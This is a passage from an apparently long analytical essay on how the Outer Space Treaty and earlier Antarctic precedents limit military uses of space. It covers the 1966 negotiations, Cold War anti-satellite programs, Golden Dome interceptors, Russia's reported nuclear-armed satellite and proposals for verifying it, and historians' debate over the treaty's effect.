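The main military worry in Antarctica today is equipment that serves both science and armed forces. Satellites in polar orbits pass near the South Pole on every circuit, so an antenna there can exchange data with them much more often than one near the equator. The United States, Norway and China operate satellite ground stations on the continent.

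China's newest base, Qinling, has attracted the most suspicion. In 2023, a year before it opened, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that its ground station could intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand and collect data on rockets launched there. They based this warning on the station's location and likely equipment, and did not establish that China would use it this way. A treaty inspector who sees an antenna cannot easily tell who will receive the data or how they will use it.

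Such equipment is weak evidence that the treaty is eroding, because this gap is as old as the treaty. In 1958, American intelligence analysts had already suggested that Antarctica might be useful for monitoring military satellites. The following year, the State Department advised its negotiators against listing the permitted peaceful uses, partly because a list might restrict the Defense Department's peaceful operations. A station that refused inspectors, or equipment that served only to direct weapons, would be much stronger evidence of erosion.

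## What the Outer Space Treaty left permitted

The Outer Space Treaty repeats much of the Antarctic Treaty's ban on military activity, but only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. It bans much less in orbit, where both superpowers already had military satellites.

### Two bans in one article

The first paragraph of Article IV bans weapons of mass destruction everywhere in space. The second paragraph covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, which the parties must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes" (U.S. Department of State text).

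| Activity | In orbit | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Deploying conventional weapons | Legal | Apparently banned |
| Military bases | Legal | Banned |
| Weapons tests | Legal, except for nuclear explosions, which the 1963 test ban forbids | Banned |
| Military maneuvers | Legal | Banned |
| Military personnel | Legal | Legal for research and other peaceful purposes |
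| Visits by other parties | No right to visit | Allowed on a basis of reciprocity, with advance notice |

According to the Arms Control Association, some analysts conclude from the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes that it could bar every kind of weapon from space. The negotiating record is strong evidence against this reading. India, Japan, Brazil and Mexico were among the countries that questioned why the second paragraph left out orbit. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, explain that both superpowers had already launched military satellites, and that a ban on these would have raised disputes that belonged in disarmament talks. The Soviet delegate said that governments would have to deal later with the use of space for exclusively peaceful purposes, which implies that he did not think the treaty had settled the matter.

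The treaty limits how governments may use the weapons it allows. Article III requires them to follow international law in space, including the United Nations Charter. Gallagher and Steinbruner argue that this requirement presumptively restricts force to self-defense and operations the Security Council has authorized. A government may therefore put a conventional weapon in orbit but not use it for an unprovoked attack.

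### What the superpowers wanted to keep

In a 1950 report, before any satellite had been launched, RAND described better intelligence about the Soviet Union as a "vital necessity" and advised the American government to prepare the political and legal ground for reconnaissance satellites. Within three years of Sputnik, the United States had launched its first satellites for photography, missile warning, navigation and communications.

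The Soviet Union had more secrets to protect than the United States and at first protested against satellites as well as spy planes. Khrushchev softened his position in 1960, after Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2. When French president Charles de Gaulle asked him about the cameras in a Soviet satellite passing over France, he said he objected to flights by airplanes, not to surveillance by satellites. By 1966 the Soviet Union also had military satellites of its own, which it would have lost under a ban.

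The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on missiles that would carry nuclear warheads through space, so neither could accept a ban on such flights. Their interest in putting conventional weapons in orbit was less definite. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that India called it "disastrous" that the ban did not cover these weapons. The superpowers left them out anyway, which shows that they wanted to keep the option but doesn't show that either had a particular weapon in mind.

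American military leaders also expected to use the freedoms the treaty left them. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 1967 that the treaty would probably lead the United States to double its military efforts in space. He said the country would need more reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance, and more research on anti-satellite weapons to counter the conventional weapons that remained legal. Wheeler was trying to reassure senators, so he had reason to stress what the armed forces would keep. Still, his testimony suggests that the armed forces were not making a large sacrifice.

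### The bargaining of 1966

The superpowers submitted very similar draft treaties on June 16, 1966. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 percent of the contents when talks began in Geneva in July.

The largest difference between the drafts was that the American one covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space. The United States readily accepted the wider scope, which, Buono writes, did not interfere with its plans. The ban on bombs in orbit therefore entered the treaty through the Soviet draft, six months after American intelligence detected the first test of the Soviet orbital missile, FOBS. Moscow either believed that the ban would not affect FOBS or did not mind if it did.

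The military clauses for the Moon took longer to negotiate. The Soviet delegation wanted to forbid military "installations" as well as bases and fortifications, and to keep military equipment off the Moon. The Americans found "installations" too vague and objected to the equipment ban because the rockets carrying astronauts had come from military research. The United States eventually accepted the word, and the Soviet Union dropped the equipment ban. Neither side lost much, since a government could still send officers and military rockets to the Moon for peaceful exploration.

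The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed more seriously about inspection. The United States wanted its representatives to be able to enter any station on a celestial body "at all times," a phrase from the Antarctic Treaty. The Soviet Union wanted visits to be reciprocal and held at agreed times, because an unexpected visitor could endanger a crew. Other delegations asked whether reciprocity meant that a country with five stations could refuse to show more than one of them to a country that had only one. Goldberg answered that a country could close its stations only to a country that had refused it entry.

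The final text requires reciprocity and reasonable notice for visits to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Goldberg told the Senate that the notice requirement did not give the host a veto, and that hiding forbidden activity on the Moon would be immensely difficult for the foreseeable future. President Johnson had omitted these conditions in December 1966, when he announced that the treaty "guarantees access to all areas and installations of celestial bodies."

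The right to visit also applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. India suggested extending it to platforms in space, but Dembling and Arons write that other delegations did not appear to take the idea seriously. The negotiators spent weeks on access to lunar stations, which did not yet exist, but left the satellites already in orbit closed to inspectors.

A dispute over ground stations that track objects in space came closest to preventing an agreement. The United States had arrangements for such stations with countries including Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a station for another party to the treaty to offer the same opportunity to all parties. Australia, for example, would have had to accept a Soviet station because it had an American one. Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned on September 22 that if Moscow insisted, the superpowers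 might be the only two countries to sign. The Soviet Union eventually settled for a clause that required host countries to "consider" requests but left them free to refuse.

Moscow was apparently willing to delay a ban on bombs in orbit for the sake of tracking stations. It may have cared more about the stations than the ban, or it may have been looking for a way to stall until a treaty suited it better politically, as State Department officials suspected. If it was stalling, the dispute is weak evidence of how much it valued either.

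The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on November 30, eight days before Johnson announced the agreement, Goldberg's list of unresolved legal problems still included the definition of outer space and rules for uses that the treaty did not prohibit. The final treaty does not define where space begins.

### Military stations and satellite killers

Both superpowers planned military bases in orbit. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory would have carried two American officers at a time, mainly to photograph the Soviet Union. It was an Air Force project, although Buono describes it as NASA's. It continued for more than two years after the treaty was signed, until the Nixon administration canceled it in 1969, when unmanned satellites could do much of the same work.

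In the 1970s the Soviet Union flew military stations, called Almaz, under the civilian name Salyut. One of them, Salyut 3, carried a cannon. This was legal because Article IV bans conventional weapons only on celestial bodies. The civilian name suggests that Moscow preferred not to advertise a military station even though the treaty allowed one.

In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing a non-nuclear anti-satellite weapon that entered an orbit close to its target's and then approached the target. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner, the United States judged the weapon too primitive to be an immediate threat. The Nixon administration protected its satellites better but reduced funding for research on non-nuclear anti-satellite weapons, because more American work might have encouraged Moscow to build a more capable weapon. When the Soviet tests stopped in 1971, American officials took this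 as a sign that both sides were holding back.

The pause lasted five years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1976, as relations worsened, and President Carter responded by developing an American weapon while trying to negotiate a ban. The talks produced no treaty. The American weapon was a small vehicle, carried on a rocket launched from an airplane, that destroyed its target by hitting it. In 1985 the United States used it to destroy one of its own aging satellites.

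No known nuclear weapon went into orbit during these years, but the treaty may not be the reason, because missiles already served the same purpose better. Anti-satellite weapons had a clearer use, since they could threaten the reconnaissance satellites that each side had come to depend on.

The treaty allowed conventional weapons in orbit, but Gallagher and Steinbruner write that neither superpower made a sustained effort to deploy space-based weapons against targets on Earth. If the treaty had been the main thing keeping weapons out of orbit, one might expect them to have deployed many conventional ones, so cost and limited usefulness must explain part of the restraint. The comparison is imperfect because a conventional bomb does far less damage than a nuclear one, which gives a government less reason to pay to put it in orbit.

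### Missile defense in orbit

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles, included plans for weapons in orbit. Article IV prohibited them only if they were nuclear. The legal obstacle was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned missile defenses based in space. The Reagan administration tried to get around it by arguing that the ban applied only to technologies that existed when the superpowers negotiated the treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

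The current American plans come from Golden Dome, a missile defense program that President Trump announced in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Reveals $3.2B in Space-Based Interceptor Awards for Golden Dome* reports that 12 companies have received 20 contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop interceptors. MeriTalk says the Space Force wants many of them in low orbit, able to attack a missile while its engines are burning, while it coasts through space or while it glides toward its target. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the first flight demonstrations are due in 2027. The companies are supposed to demonstrate the capability by 2028, and Fortune (2026) calls the interceptors "key but unproven."

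Golden Dome may need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). As a rough calculation, if an interceptor can reach a missile up to 600 kilometers away before the missile's engines stop, it covers about 1.1 million square kilometers, or 1/450 of the Earth's surface. The United States would then need about 450 evenly spread interceptors to keep an average of one within reach of any launch site, and about 4,500 to stop ten missiles fired together from the same area.

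Cost may end the interceptor program before any treaty does. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the interceptor network could cost more than $700 billion, nearly four times the $185 billion the article gives for Golden Dome as a whole. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said the government will give up the interceptors if they prove too expensive. The Pentagon has dropped several companies from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from the work on control software, reportedly because of poor results in early tests.

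Article IV still rules out one design, a nuclear-armed interceptor based in orbit. The Joint Chiefs apparently wanted to keep that option in 1963. Interceptors that can hit a missile directly have less need of a nuclear warhead, so the absence of such a weapon today may not be a sign that the treaty restrained the Pentagon.

### An empty ban or a narrow bargain

When the treaty was new, critics most often said that it banned only what neither superpower wanted to do. The Chicago Tribune wrote that there was "nothing to gain" from a military installation on the Moon. The exemptions give this view a good deal of support, since both governments kept the military uses of space they had already adopted, and neither was building what it gave up on the Moon.

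The United States and the Soviet Union may have needed the Outer Space Treaty's exemptions to agree on any ban at all. Closing orbit to all military activity would have meant giving up their reconnaissance satellites, which neither was prepared to do. Those satellites also made the narrow ban easier to accept, because they helped each side monitor the other without inspections in orbit.

Anti-satellite weapons helped in a different way, by reducing the harm to a state if its rival cheated. In the earlier game of mutual fear, a state that abstained while its rival deployed got a payoff of 1, so it would abstain only if it was more than 50 percent confident that its rival would too. Suppose an interceptor raises that payoff to 1.5. If p is the probability that the rival abstains, abstaining is then worth 1.5 + 2.5p and deploying is still worth 2 + p, so the state needs only a little over 33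 percent confidence. But the same interceptors could attack the satellites that monitored the ban. The ABM Treaty later dealt with part of this problem by forbidding interference with satellites that checked compliance with its own limits.

More ambitious agreements have fared worse. The Moon Treaty of 1979 would have put the use of lunar resources under an international regime, and Buono writes that it failed because both superpowers insisted on their right to exploit them. The ABM Treaty banned weapons that one superpower later wanted, and it lasted thirty years. The Outer Space Treaty is still in force, but that is weak evidence that it restrained anyone, since a ban on something nobody wants would probably last too.

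The idea that the treaty was a worthwhile bargain fits its ban on bombs in orbit better than its ban on bases on the Moon. The United States feared Soviet bombs in orbit enough to deploy Programs 505 and 437, so it gained something from a Soviet promise not to put them there, even though it gave up little in return. In 1966, American officials worried more about territorial claims on the Moon than about missile bases there. Article II, which forbids any country to claim territory in space, addressed that worry more directly than the ban on bases did.

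## Russia's reported nuclear anti-satellite weapon

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that it could station in orbit. If they are right, Russia is developing a weapon that Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, to which it is a party, forbids it to deploy. By the end of November 2026 nobody had publicly shown that Russia had put one in orbit, so the case is evidence of how the ban affects a government that may be preparing to break it.

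### The American and German claims

On February 14, 2024, Mike Turner, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, warned of a serious national security threat without saying what it was. The next day the White House confirmed that he meant a Russian anti-satellite weapon, and said Russia had not yet deployed it. American intelligence agencies had been following the program for almost a decade, according to SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute. President Putin replied that Russia was "categorically against" putting nuclear weapons in space, according to *Moscova testează componente pentru arme antisatelit, susțin oficiali americani*, a Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

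The United States has since described the program in firmer terms. In October 2026 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that "Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon." The agency warned that such a weapon could quickly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, as quoted in David (2026), *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*.

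On November 23 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Russia had built a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S and had kept it ready for launch near Moscow for several years. Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December* says that NATO governments warned one another in early November of a possible launch within 60 days. The German outlets did not name their sources, and The Vanguard USA's *German Media* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed the account. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that Germany's foreign intelligence service and Space Command would neither confirm nor deny it.

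The German report is hard to reconcile with some earlier American statements. If Sputnik-S has been ready for several years, Russia finished it around the time American officials were still disagreeing over whether the program had produced even a prototype. The Defense Intelligence Agency also wrote in October that Russia "is developing" the satellite. The agency may have meant the whole weapon, including the warhead, or may have had reasons to say less than it knew.

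UNN's *Russia may deploy nuclear weapons in space* (2026) reports that the Western intelligence concerns Russia's readiness to launch, and that there is no confirmed decision or launch date. Pavel Podvig, an arms control researcher at the United Nations, considers a launch extremely unlikely, according to Cooperativa's *Inteligencia occidental alerta sobre posible despliegue de un arma nuclear rusa* (2026). Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova rejected the story, saying that Russia was keeping to the 1967 treaty and that the allegations served to justify a 35-billion-euro German military space program, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Russland dementiert Berichte über Atomwaffe im Weltraum*.

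### Cosmos 2553

The only hardware outsiders can observe is Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022, weeks before it invaded Ukraine. Головне в Україні's *Росія запустила у космос апарат із антисупутниковою зброєю* dates the launch to February 5, while *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) gives February 2.

Cosmos 2553 circles the Earth in an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometers up, at the outer edge of low orbit, where natural radiation is strong. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the only other satellites known to be there were eleven dead ones, ten American and one Russian. An analyst told the publication that the orbit would suit a radar satellite for observing the Earth, and possibly also tests of how to deploy a nuclear weapon in orbit.

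Russia has said that it is testing how electronic components withstand radiation. According to SWP, Washington does not believe this because the radiation in the satellite's orbit is very high, but not high enough to justify the tests Moscow described. Danagoulian cites another Russian explanation, that the satellite belongs to a radar system called Neitron. One satellite could do both jobs, so the two explanations do not necessarily conflict.

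American officials say Cosmos 2553 carries no nuclear weapon but is testing components for one. According to SWP, American media citing government sources have reported that it carries a dummy warhead. German security sources now think the satellite was probably used to study how radiation from a nuclear explosion affects other satellites. None of these sources has publicly shown what is on board.

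Independent companies have established more about how the satellite moves. In November 2024, radar data from LeoLabs, which tracks objects in orbit, suggested that it was tumbling, and in December the company raised its assessment to "high confidence." The Jerusalem Post reports that optical tracking by another firm, Slingshot Aerospace, also showed erratic movement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies concluded that the satellite was probably no longer working, according to NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025). But Particle.news' *Russian Satellite Allegedly Linked to Nuclear ASAT Program Shows Erratic Behavior* mentions later signs of partial stabilization. A failure would have set back whatever program the satellite served, but it would not show which program that was.

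### Why Russia might want one now

During the Cold War, a military planner could hope to cripple an enemy's satellite fleet by hitting a few satellites. Starlink, the American company SpaceX's communications network, would keep working after losing a few. It had 7,852 working satellites in March 2026, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026). Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2021, but at one missile per satellite it would need 3,926 missiles to remove half of Starlink. A nuclear explosion could damage thousands of satellites by creating a radiation belt.

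Starlink also matters in Russia's war in Ukraine, because Ukraine's forces depend on it. Russia told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation." Stein argues that Soviet and Russian planners have long treated attacks on American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war, and invested in the means to carry them out to keep their own nuclear deterrent credible.

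Estimates of the damage differ mainly in how quickly satellites would fail. General Stephen Whiting, the head of U.S. Space Command, expects about a third of satellites in low orbit to fail within hours or days and the rest over the following months. Vesti.bg's *Кремъл готви ядрен сателит за изстрелване до 60 дни* (2026) describes a model from the universities of Wisconsin and Princeton in which a one-megaton explosion at 500 kilometers disables about 3 percent at once and up to 98 percent within a week. Huber cautions that the effects of trapped radiation are hard to predict.

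Russia would also lose its own satellites in low orbit, as would China, its most important partner. In 2024 the Journal counted 6,700 American satellites in low orbit and 780 Chinese ones, so the United States had far more to lose, but the loss would still matter to China. According to Vesti.bg, Bleddyn Bowen of Durham University also objects that the explosion could destroy electricity substations in European Russia, and that another nuclear power might mistake it for the start of a full nuclear attack. German security sources still see a possible advantage for Russia, because Western forces depend more heavily on satellites.

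Bowen's most important objection is that Russia does not need to keep the warhead in orbit, where technicians cannot service it and debris or an enemy could damage it. A nuclear missile on the ground could reach the same satellites when Russia wanted to attack them. Neither the test ban nor the Outer Space Treaty forbids keeping such a missile ready, as the United States did in Program 437. Whether the Outer Space Treaty restrains Russia therefore depends on what advantage an orbital weapon would have over a ground-based missile.

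Huber suggests one answer, that a warhead already in orbit would not have to get past missile defenses. That would matter more if the United States deployed the thousands of orbital interceptors that Golden Dome may require. The other answer is intimidation. According to Dnews' *Γερμανικά δημοσιεύματα*, almost all Western intelligence services think Moscow mainly wants the deterrent effect. A warhead in orbit would threaten satellites every day without Russia having to launch anything, the kind of peacetime pressure that worried Kennedy.

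### The votes at the United Nations

The United States and Japan brought the issue to the Security Council in April 2024. Their draft resolution affirmed that parties to the Outer Space Treaty must not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also urged governments not to develop such weapons specifically for use in space. This request went beyond Article IV, under which a government may design, build and store such a weapon as long as it does not put it in space.

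Russia and China proposed an amendment calling on governments to keep weapons of every kind out of space. It received seven of the nine votes it needed, with seven against and one abstention. The Council then voted on the original draft on April 24. Thirteen members supported it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a government that was following the rules would refuse to reaffirm them. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that the treaty already banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and that the sponsors had singled out those weapons while leaving others unrestricted. China also considered the draft incomplete without the amendment. Russia's argument explains why it wanted a broader text, but does not fully explain the veto, since reaffirming a ban that Russia says it respects would have required nothing new.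 However, the draft also asked states not to develop such weapons, which would have been a new commitment. Russia may have objected to that request because it had such a program, or because it expected the United States to use the resolution against it whether or not it had one.

On May 20 the Council rejected a Russian draft for a ban on all weapons in space, again by seven votes to seven with one abstention. American officials called it a distraction from the veto. They have long objected to such bans, arguing that nobody could verify them and that they would still allow weapons launched from the ground. Both objections also apply to Article IV, which the United States wanted the Council to reaffirm.

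But the American refusal also protected military options. Dnews reports that in September 2026 the United States acknowledged having weapons in orbit, and a ban on all weapons in space would outlaw the interceptors planned for Golden Dome. Russia proposed to ban something the United States wanted, just as the Soviet seabed draft of 1969 would have removed American listening devices.

In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted to renew its support for the treaty. Russia voted against the resolution, which is not binding and created no means of inspection.

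### Finding a warhead in orbit

In *The Continued Entanglement*, Blount (2026) points out that governments accepted the 1963 test ban without special verification because they assumed that a nuclear explosion in space would be obvious. A warhead sitting inside a satellite could not be detected that way. In the 1960s the Pentagon considered fitting "nuclear material detectors" to a satellite inspector called Program 922, but Porteous writes that it lost its funding and never flew.

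The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits on the Moon but not in orbit, and a government that wants to watch another's launch needs that government's agreement. Porteous proposed in 2025 that governments agree on safe distances for inspecting satellites, on sensors that detect nuclear material without revealing other secrets, and on advance notice of launches with nuclear payloads. The notice would help inspectors avoid mistaking a nuclear power source for a bomb, but a government hiding a warhead would not give such notice.

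Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at MIT, proposed a way to inspect a satellite without its owner's cooperation. Cosmos 2553 flies through a natural radiation belt full of fast protons. When protons strike the heavy uranium case of a thermonuclear weapon, they knock out neutrons, which a small inspecting satellite could detect from 4 kilometers away. He chose that distance because satellites have passed one another at 4 to 10 kilometers without causing a serious political crisis.

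The signal would be weak. By Danagoulian's figures, a weapon in that orbit would release about 91 billion neutrons in six hours, but only about seven an hour would reach a detector 30 centimeters square. The detector would register roughly one neutron every 35 hours, after allowing for its efficiency and the time lost to interference. In 7.2 days it would register about five on average, which gives a 99 percent chance of recording at least one. He calculates that background neutrons would produce fewer than 0.011 false counts in the same period, so even one neutron would be significant.

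24tv.ua's *Росія розробляє космічну ядерну зброю* says that ten inspectors could finish in about 15 hours. Moving closer would also shorten the time, because the signal grows with the inverse square of the distance. A single detector at 1 kilometer would need one-sixteenth of the time, or about 11 hours.

The method depends on the satellite's altitude, because the useful protons are concentrated between roughly 1,800 and 3,700 kilometers. If Russia put Sputnik-S much lower, among the satellites it was meant to threaten, the natural signal would be far weaker. A dummy warhead containing uranium might also look like a real one. Nobody has yet flown the detector, so its performance has only been calculated.

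Huber's proposal would work in lower orbits because the inspecting satellite supplies its own radiation, a beam of high-energy photons that splits nuclei in a warhead and releases neutrons. The target satellite's owner would have to cooperate. Huber uses Starlink as his test case because he doubts that Russia or China would accept a system that examined only satellites Washington considered suspicious. Checking every Starlink satellite within five years, with a 90 percent chance of detecting a single warhead, would take 69 inspecting satellites that match orbits with their targets.

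Checking a random tenth would take 17. Any one hidden warhead would then have a 10 percent chance of being selected and, if selected, a 90 percent chance of being found, or 9 percent overall. If a government hid five, the chance that inspectors would find at least one would be 1 − 0.91<sup>5</sup>, or about 38 percent. That might deter a government that feared exposure, but it would give little protection against a government that needed only one warhead and meant to use it within months.

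Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, accepted a ban without inspection in 1963 because he expected few objects in orbit. Huber counts 16,946 satellites and other payloads there today, so that reason no longer holds. Even a successful inspection in orbit would come after the violation. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns that once the weapon is in orbit, preventing its use would probably be impossible. A suspicious government might learn more by examining the satellite before launch, but the treaty gives no one the right to do so.

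### What the ban has done so far

Russia has not clearly violated Article IV on the evidence available. A nuclear-armed satellite would be legal while it remained on the ground, just as the Soviet orbital missiles were legal in their silos, and a dummy warhead in orbit would not be a nuclear weapon. The treaty does not ban developing such a weapon, so Russia's reported work on one is not evidence that the treaty has already failed, although some people say it is. But if the American account is right, the ban has not ended Russia's interest in putting a nuclear weapon in orbit.

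The treaty gives other governments a standard to judge Russia by. In 1967 American officials read Article IV narrowly enough to excuse the Soviet orbital missile, but a satellite carrying a warhead around the Earth for months would break the treaty under any reading they considered. The United States could therefore accuse Russia of preparing to break an existing promise, and thirteen Security Council members supported a draft resolution reaffirming that promise. China's abstention suggests that Russia could not count on its closest partner to defend its veto.

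Russia has also denied the program and remained in the treaty. It could have given notice of withdrawal after the American disclosure and been legally free to deploy the weapon a year later. It may have stayed because it had no such plans, because it wanted to avoid the political damage of leaving, or because it intended to cheat. Russia's violation of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a reason to take the last possibility seriously.

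A secret weapon does not deter anyone, so denying that it exists works against a government that wants a deterrent. Russia could announce that it had put a nuclear-armed satellite in orbit, but it would then be admitting a violation of the Outer Space Treaty. Keeping the satellite on the ground while Western officials warn about it may let Russia intimidate other countries to some extent without admitting a violation. If so, the treaty would be influencing Russia's behavior by giving it a reason to prefer an ambiguous threat to an open deployment.

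The political penalty is only one possible explanation for why Russia has not launched Sputnik-S, if it exists. The weapon may be unfinished, or Russia may be waiting because using it would destroy Russia's own satellites, anger China or work no better than launching a missile from a silo. A launch would show that the political penalty was too small to stop Russia once it wanted to deploy the weapon. Continued waiting would be weaker evidence that the penalty restrained Russia, because any of the other reasons could also explain the delay.

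## Historians on the arms race that did not happen

Historians have argued for decades about whether the Outer Space Treaty kept American and Soviet nuclear weapons out of orbit during the Cold War. Both those who praise the treaty and those who dismiss it rely on claims about what would have happened without it. It is too early to say whether the treaty will keep a Russian nuclear weapon out of orbit.

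### How to argue a counterfactual

A historian who argues a counterfactual changes one condition and keeps everything else as plausible as possible. The best condition to change is one that could easily have been different. The historian then asks who would have acted differently, and whether they had the money and plans to do so.

Kennedy's decision in 1962 to seek a ban on bombs in orbit without inspection is a good one to change in a counterfactual, because it is easy to imagine him deciding otherwise. His advisers had unanimously recommended the opposite, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). If he had followed their advice, Moscow, which was wary of inspection, would probably have refused, and there would have been no United Nations resolution in 1963. But the two countries might have built exactly the same weapons without it. The United States had no program to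 put bombs in orbit, and the Soviet Union was already designing its orbital missile, FOBS, which it deployed despite the ban.

Removing only the 1967 treaty changes even less, because the resolution and the test ban would still exist. A historian could remove those too, but would then have to explain why leaders who worried about fallout and wanted to protect their satellites never reached any agreement. Larger changes are more likely to produce an arms race, but they also make it harder to keep the rest of the history plausible.

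### The skeptics

Walter McDougall, a historian of the space age, thought the treaty was "all show and no substance" as a way to keep military competition out of space. *The Province of All Mankind* also quotes his joke that diplomats celebrated as if the treaty had stopped astronauts and cosmonauts from fighting a colonial war on the Moon with ray guns. But he credited the treaty with opening space to developing countries and helping space technology develop in an orderly way.

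The joke is fair as a description of the ban on lunar bases, since the American plans for them had ended years earlier. It is less fair about the ban on bombs in orbit, because the Joint Chiefs had tried to keep that option. McDougall was also writing during the debate over Reagan's missile defense program, when the gaps in the treaty seemed especially important because the United States was considering weapons in orbit that the treaty did not ban.

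The political scientist Everett Dolman called the treaty "a slick diplomatic maneuver" that gained time for the United States and checked Soviet expansion. He sounds even more dismissive than McDougall but credits the treaty with a larger effect, because his claim implies that the Soviet Union would have expanded further without it.

Some evidence supports Dolman. In early 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon, and American officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before people landed there. The treaty also strengthened the legal case for American reconnaissance satellites, and Gallagher and Steinbruner write that the United States accepted obligations to other countries in return. But by 1966 the Soviet Union also had military satellites, which the same rules protected. And American fear that the Soviet Union might claim the Moon does not show that it planned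 to. Dolman's evidence is therefore stronger on American aims than on Soviet concessions.

Dolman also mocked the negotiations as a contest over "who could out-cooperate whom." But a government that wants to look more peaceful than its rival may still give up something real to do so.

According to Buono, many scholars argue instead that the superpowers would never have signed if they had had the technology to put useful weapons in space. That is plausible, given that American planners in 1963 wanted to consider deploying any decisive orbital weapon that no binding agreement prohibited. But this argument is about what would have happened with different technology, not without the treaty, so it can explain why governments signed but doesn't show that the ban had no effect later. If governments will accept a ban only while a weapon is useless, an early treaty may be the only kind available,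 and it could matter through lock-in, by still binding them once the weapon becomes useful.

### The case for the treaty

Hal Brands, a historian of American foreign policy, argues that the Outer Space Treaty was part of a successful effort by Johnson's government against the arms race, and that it created an atmosphere in which the superpowers could reach more ambitious agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and missile defenses. That could be true even if the treaty kept no bombs out of orbit because nobody wanted to put them there.

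American officials hoped for this effect. In August 1966 Secretary of State Rusk told Ambassador Goldberg, the American negotiator, that a quick agreement would show that the superpowers could cooperate "even in the face of the Vietnam conflict." After the Soviet FOBS tests, Keeny of the White House staff warned that hasty accusations would "degrade the Treaty in the eyes of the world," which suggests that officials thought the treaty's reputation was worth protecting.

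It is harder to show that the later agreements depended on the space treaty. The same leaders wanted better relations and had the same reasons to limit their weapons, so they might have reached those agreements without it. Brands's case would be stronger if Soviet papers showed that officials accepted a later proposal because the space treaty had worked.

Helen Caldicott and Craig Eisendrath, who campaign for arms control, emphasize the treaty's durability. They acknowledge worrying loopholes but think it can seriously help to confine the arms race to Earth. Durability is better evidence of restraint if someone wanted the banned weapon while the treaty was in force, as was the case in the 1980s. *The Province of All Mankind* describes Project Excalibur, physicist Edward Teller's idea for using a nuclear explosion to power a cluster of X-ray lasers aimed at Soviet missiles.

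Article IV would have prohibited the United States from keeping Excalibur in orbit. The United States could have tried to get around the ban by launching the device only after an attack began, much as the Soviet Union kept FOBS in its silos. The United States never deployed Excalibur, but that alone does not show that the treaty was the reason. A record of officials rejecting an orbital version because of Article IV would be much better evidence.

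### A decade of agreement before the treaty

Buono thinks the skeptics' and the admirers' accounts are both incomplete. He compares keeping weapons out of space to toppling a vending machine with a series of small pushes. Eisenhower's government put civilians in charge of NASA, the United Nations set up a committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, and the superpowers discussed arms control and joint space projects. In 1961 the General Assembly declared that international law applied in space and that no country could claim territory there. The test ban and the resolution against bombs in orbit followed in 1963. In Buono's view, none of these steps was enough alone, but together they created a consensus that the 1967 treaty turned into law.

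In his account, the negotiations moved quickly because diplomats had already settled many of the principles, so their speed need not mean that the subject was trivial. His account also makes the treaty look less important, because if the consensus existed by 1966, it would have influenced governments without a treaty, at least for a while.

Buono's own counterfactual therefore removes the superpowers' agreement on basic principles as well as the treaty. He speculates that without that agreement in the late 1960s, rivalry might have pushed them toward the future that the U.S. Air Force wanted. The Air Force's secretary, Eugene Zuckert, said in 1962 that if anyone controlled space militarily, the Air Force's job was to make sure it was the United States. Buono also cites a long-range planning document that imagined an "Earth Military Orbital Space Force."

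But the Air Force did not control its budget. The government canceled the Air Force's space plane, Dyna-Soar, and its satellite interceptor, SAINT, as well as less practical projects. Buono argues that even with the money and technology, weapons in space would have been far from certain because of political and ethical opposition. That opposition helped produce the treaty, but it could also have stopped the weapons without one.

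The consensus did not last. In 1976, a panel that President Ford had commissioned concluded that treating space as a sanctuary was "neither enforceable nor verifiable." The legal ban on nuclear weapons in orbit remained in force after the consensus that produced it had ended. This is the best reason to think the treaty added something to the earlier declarations, although the ban could also have survived because nobody found a good use for the weapons.

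### Restraint without a treaty

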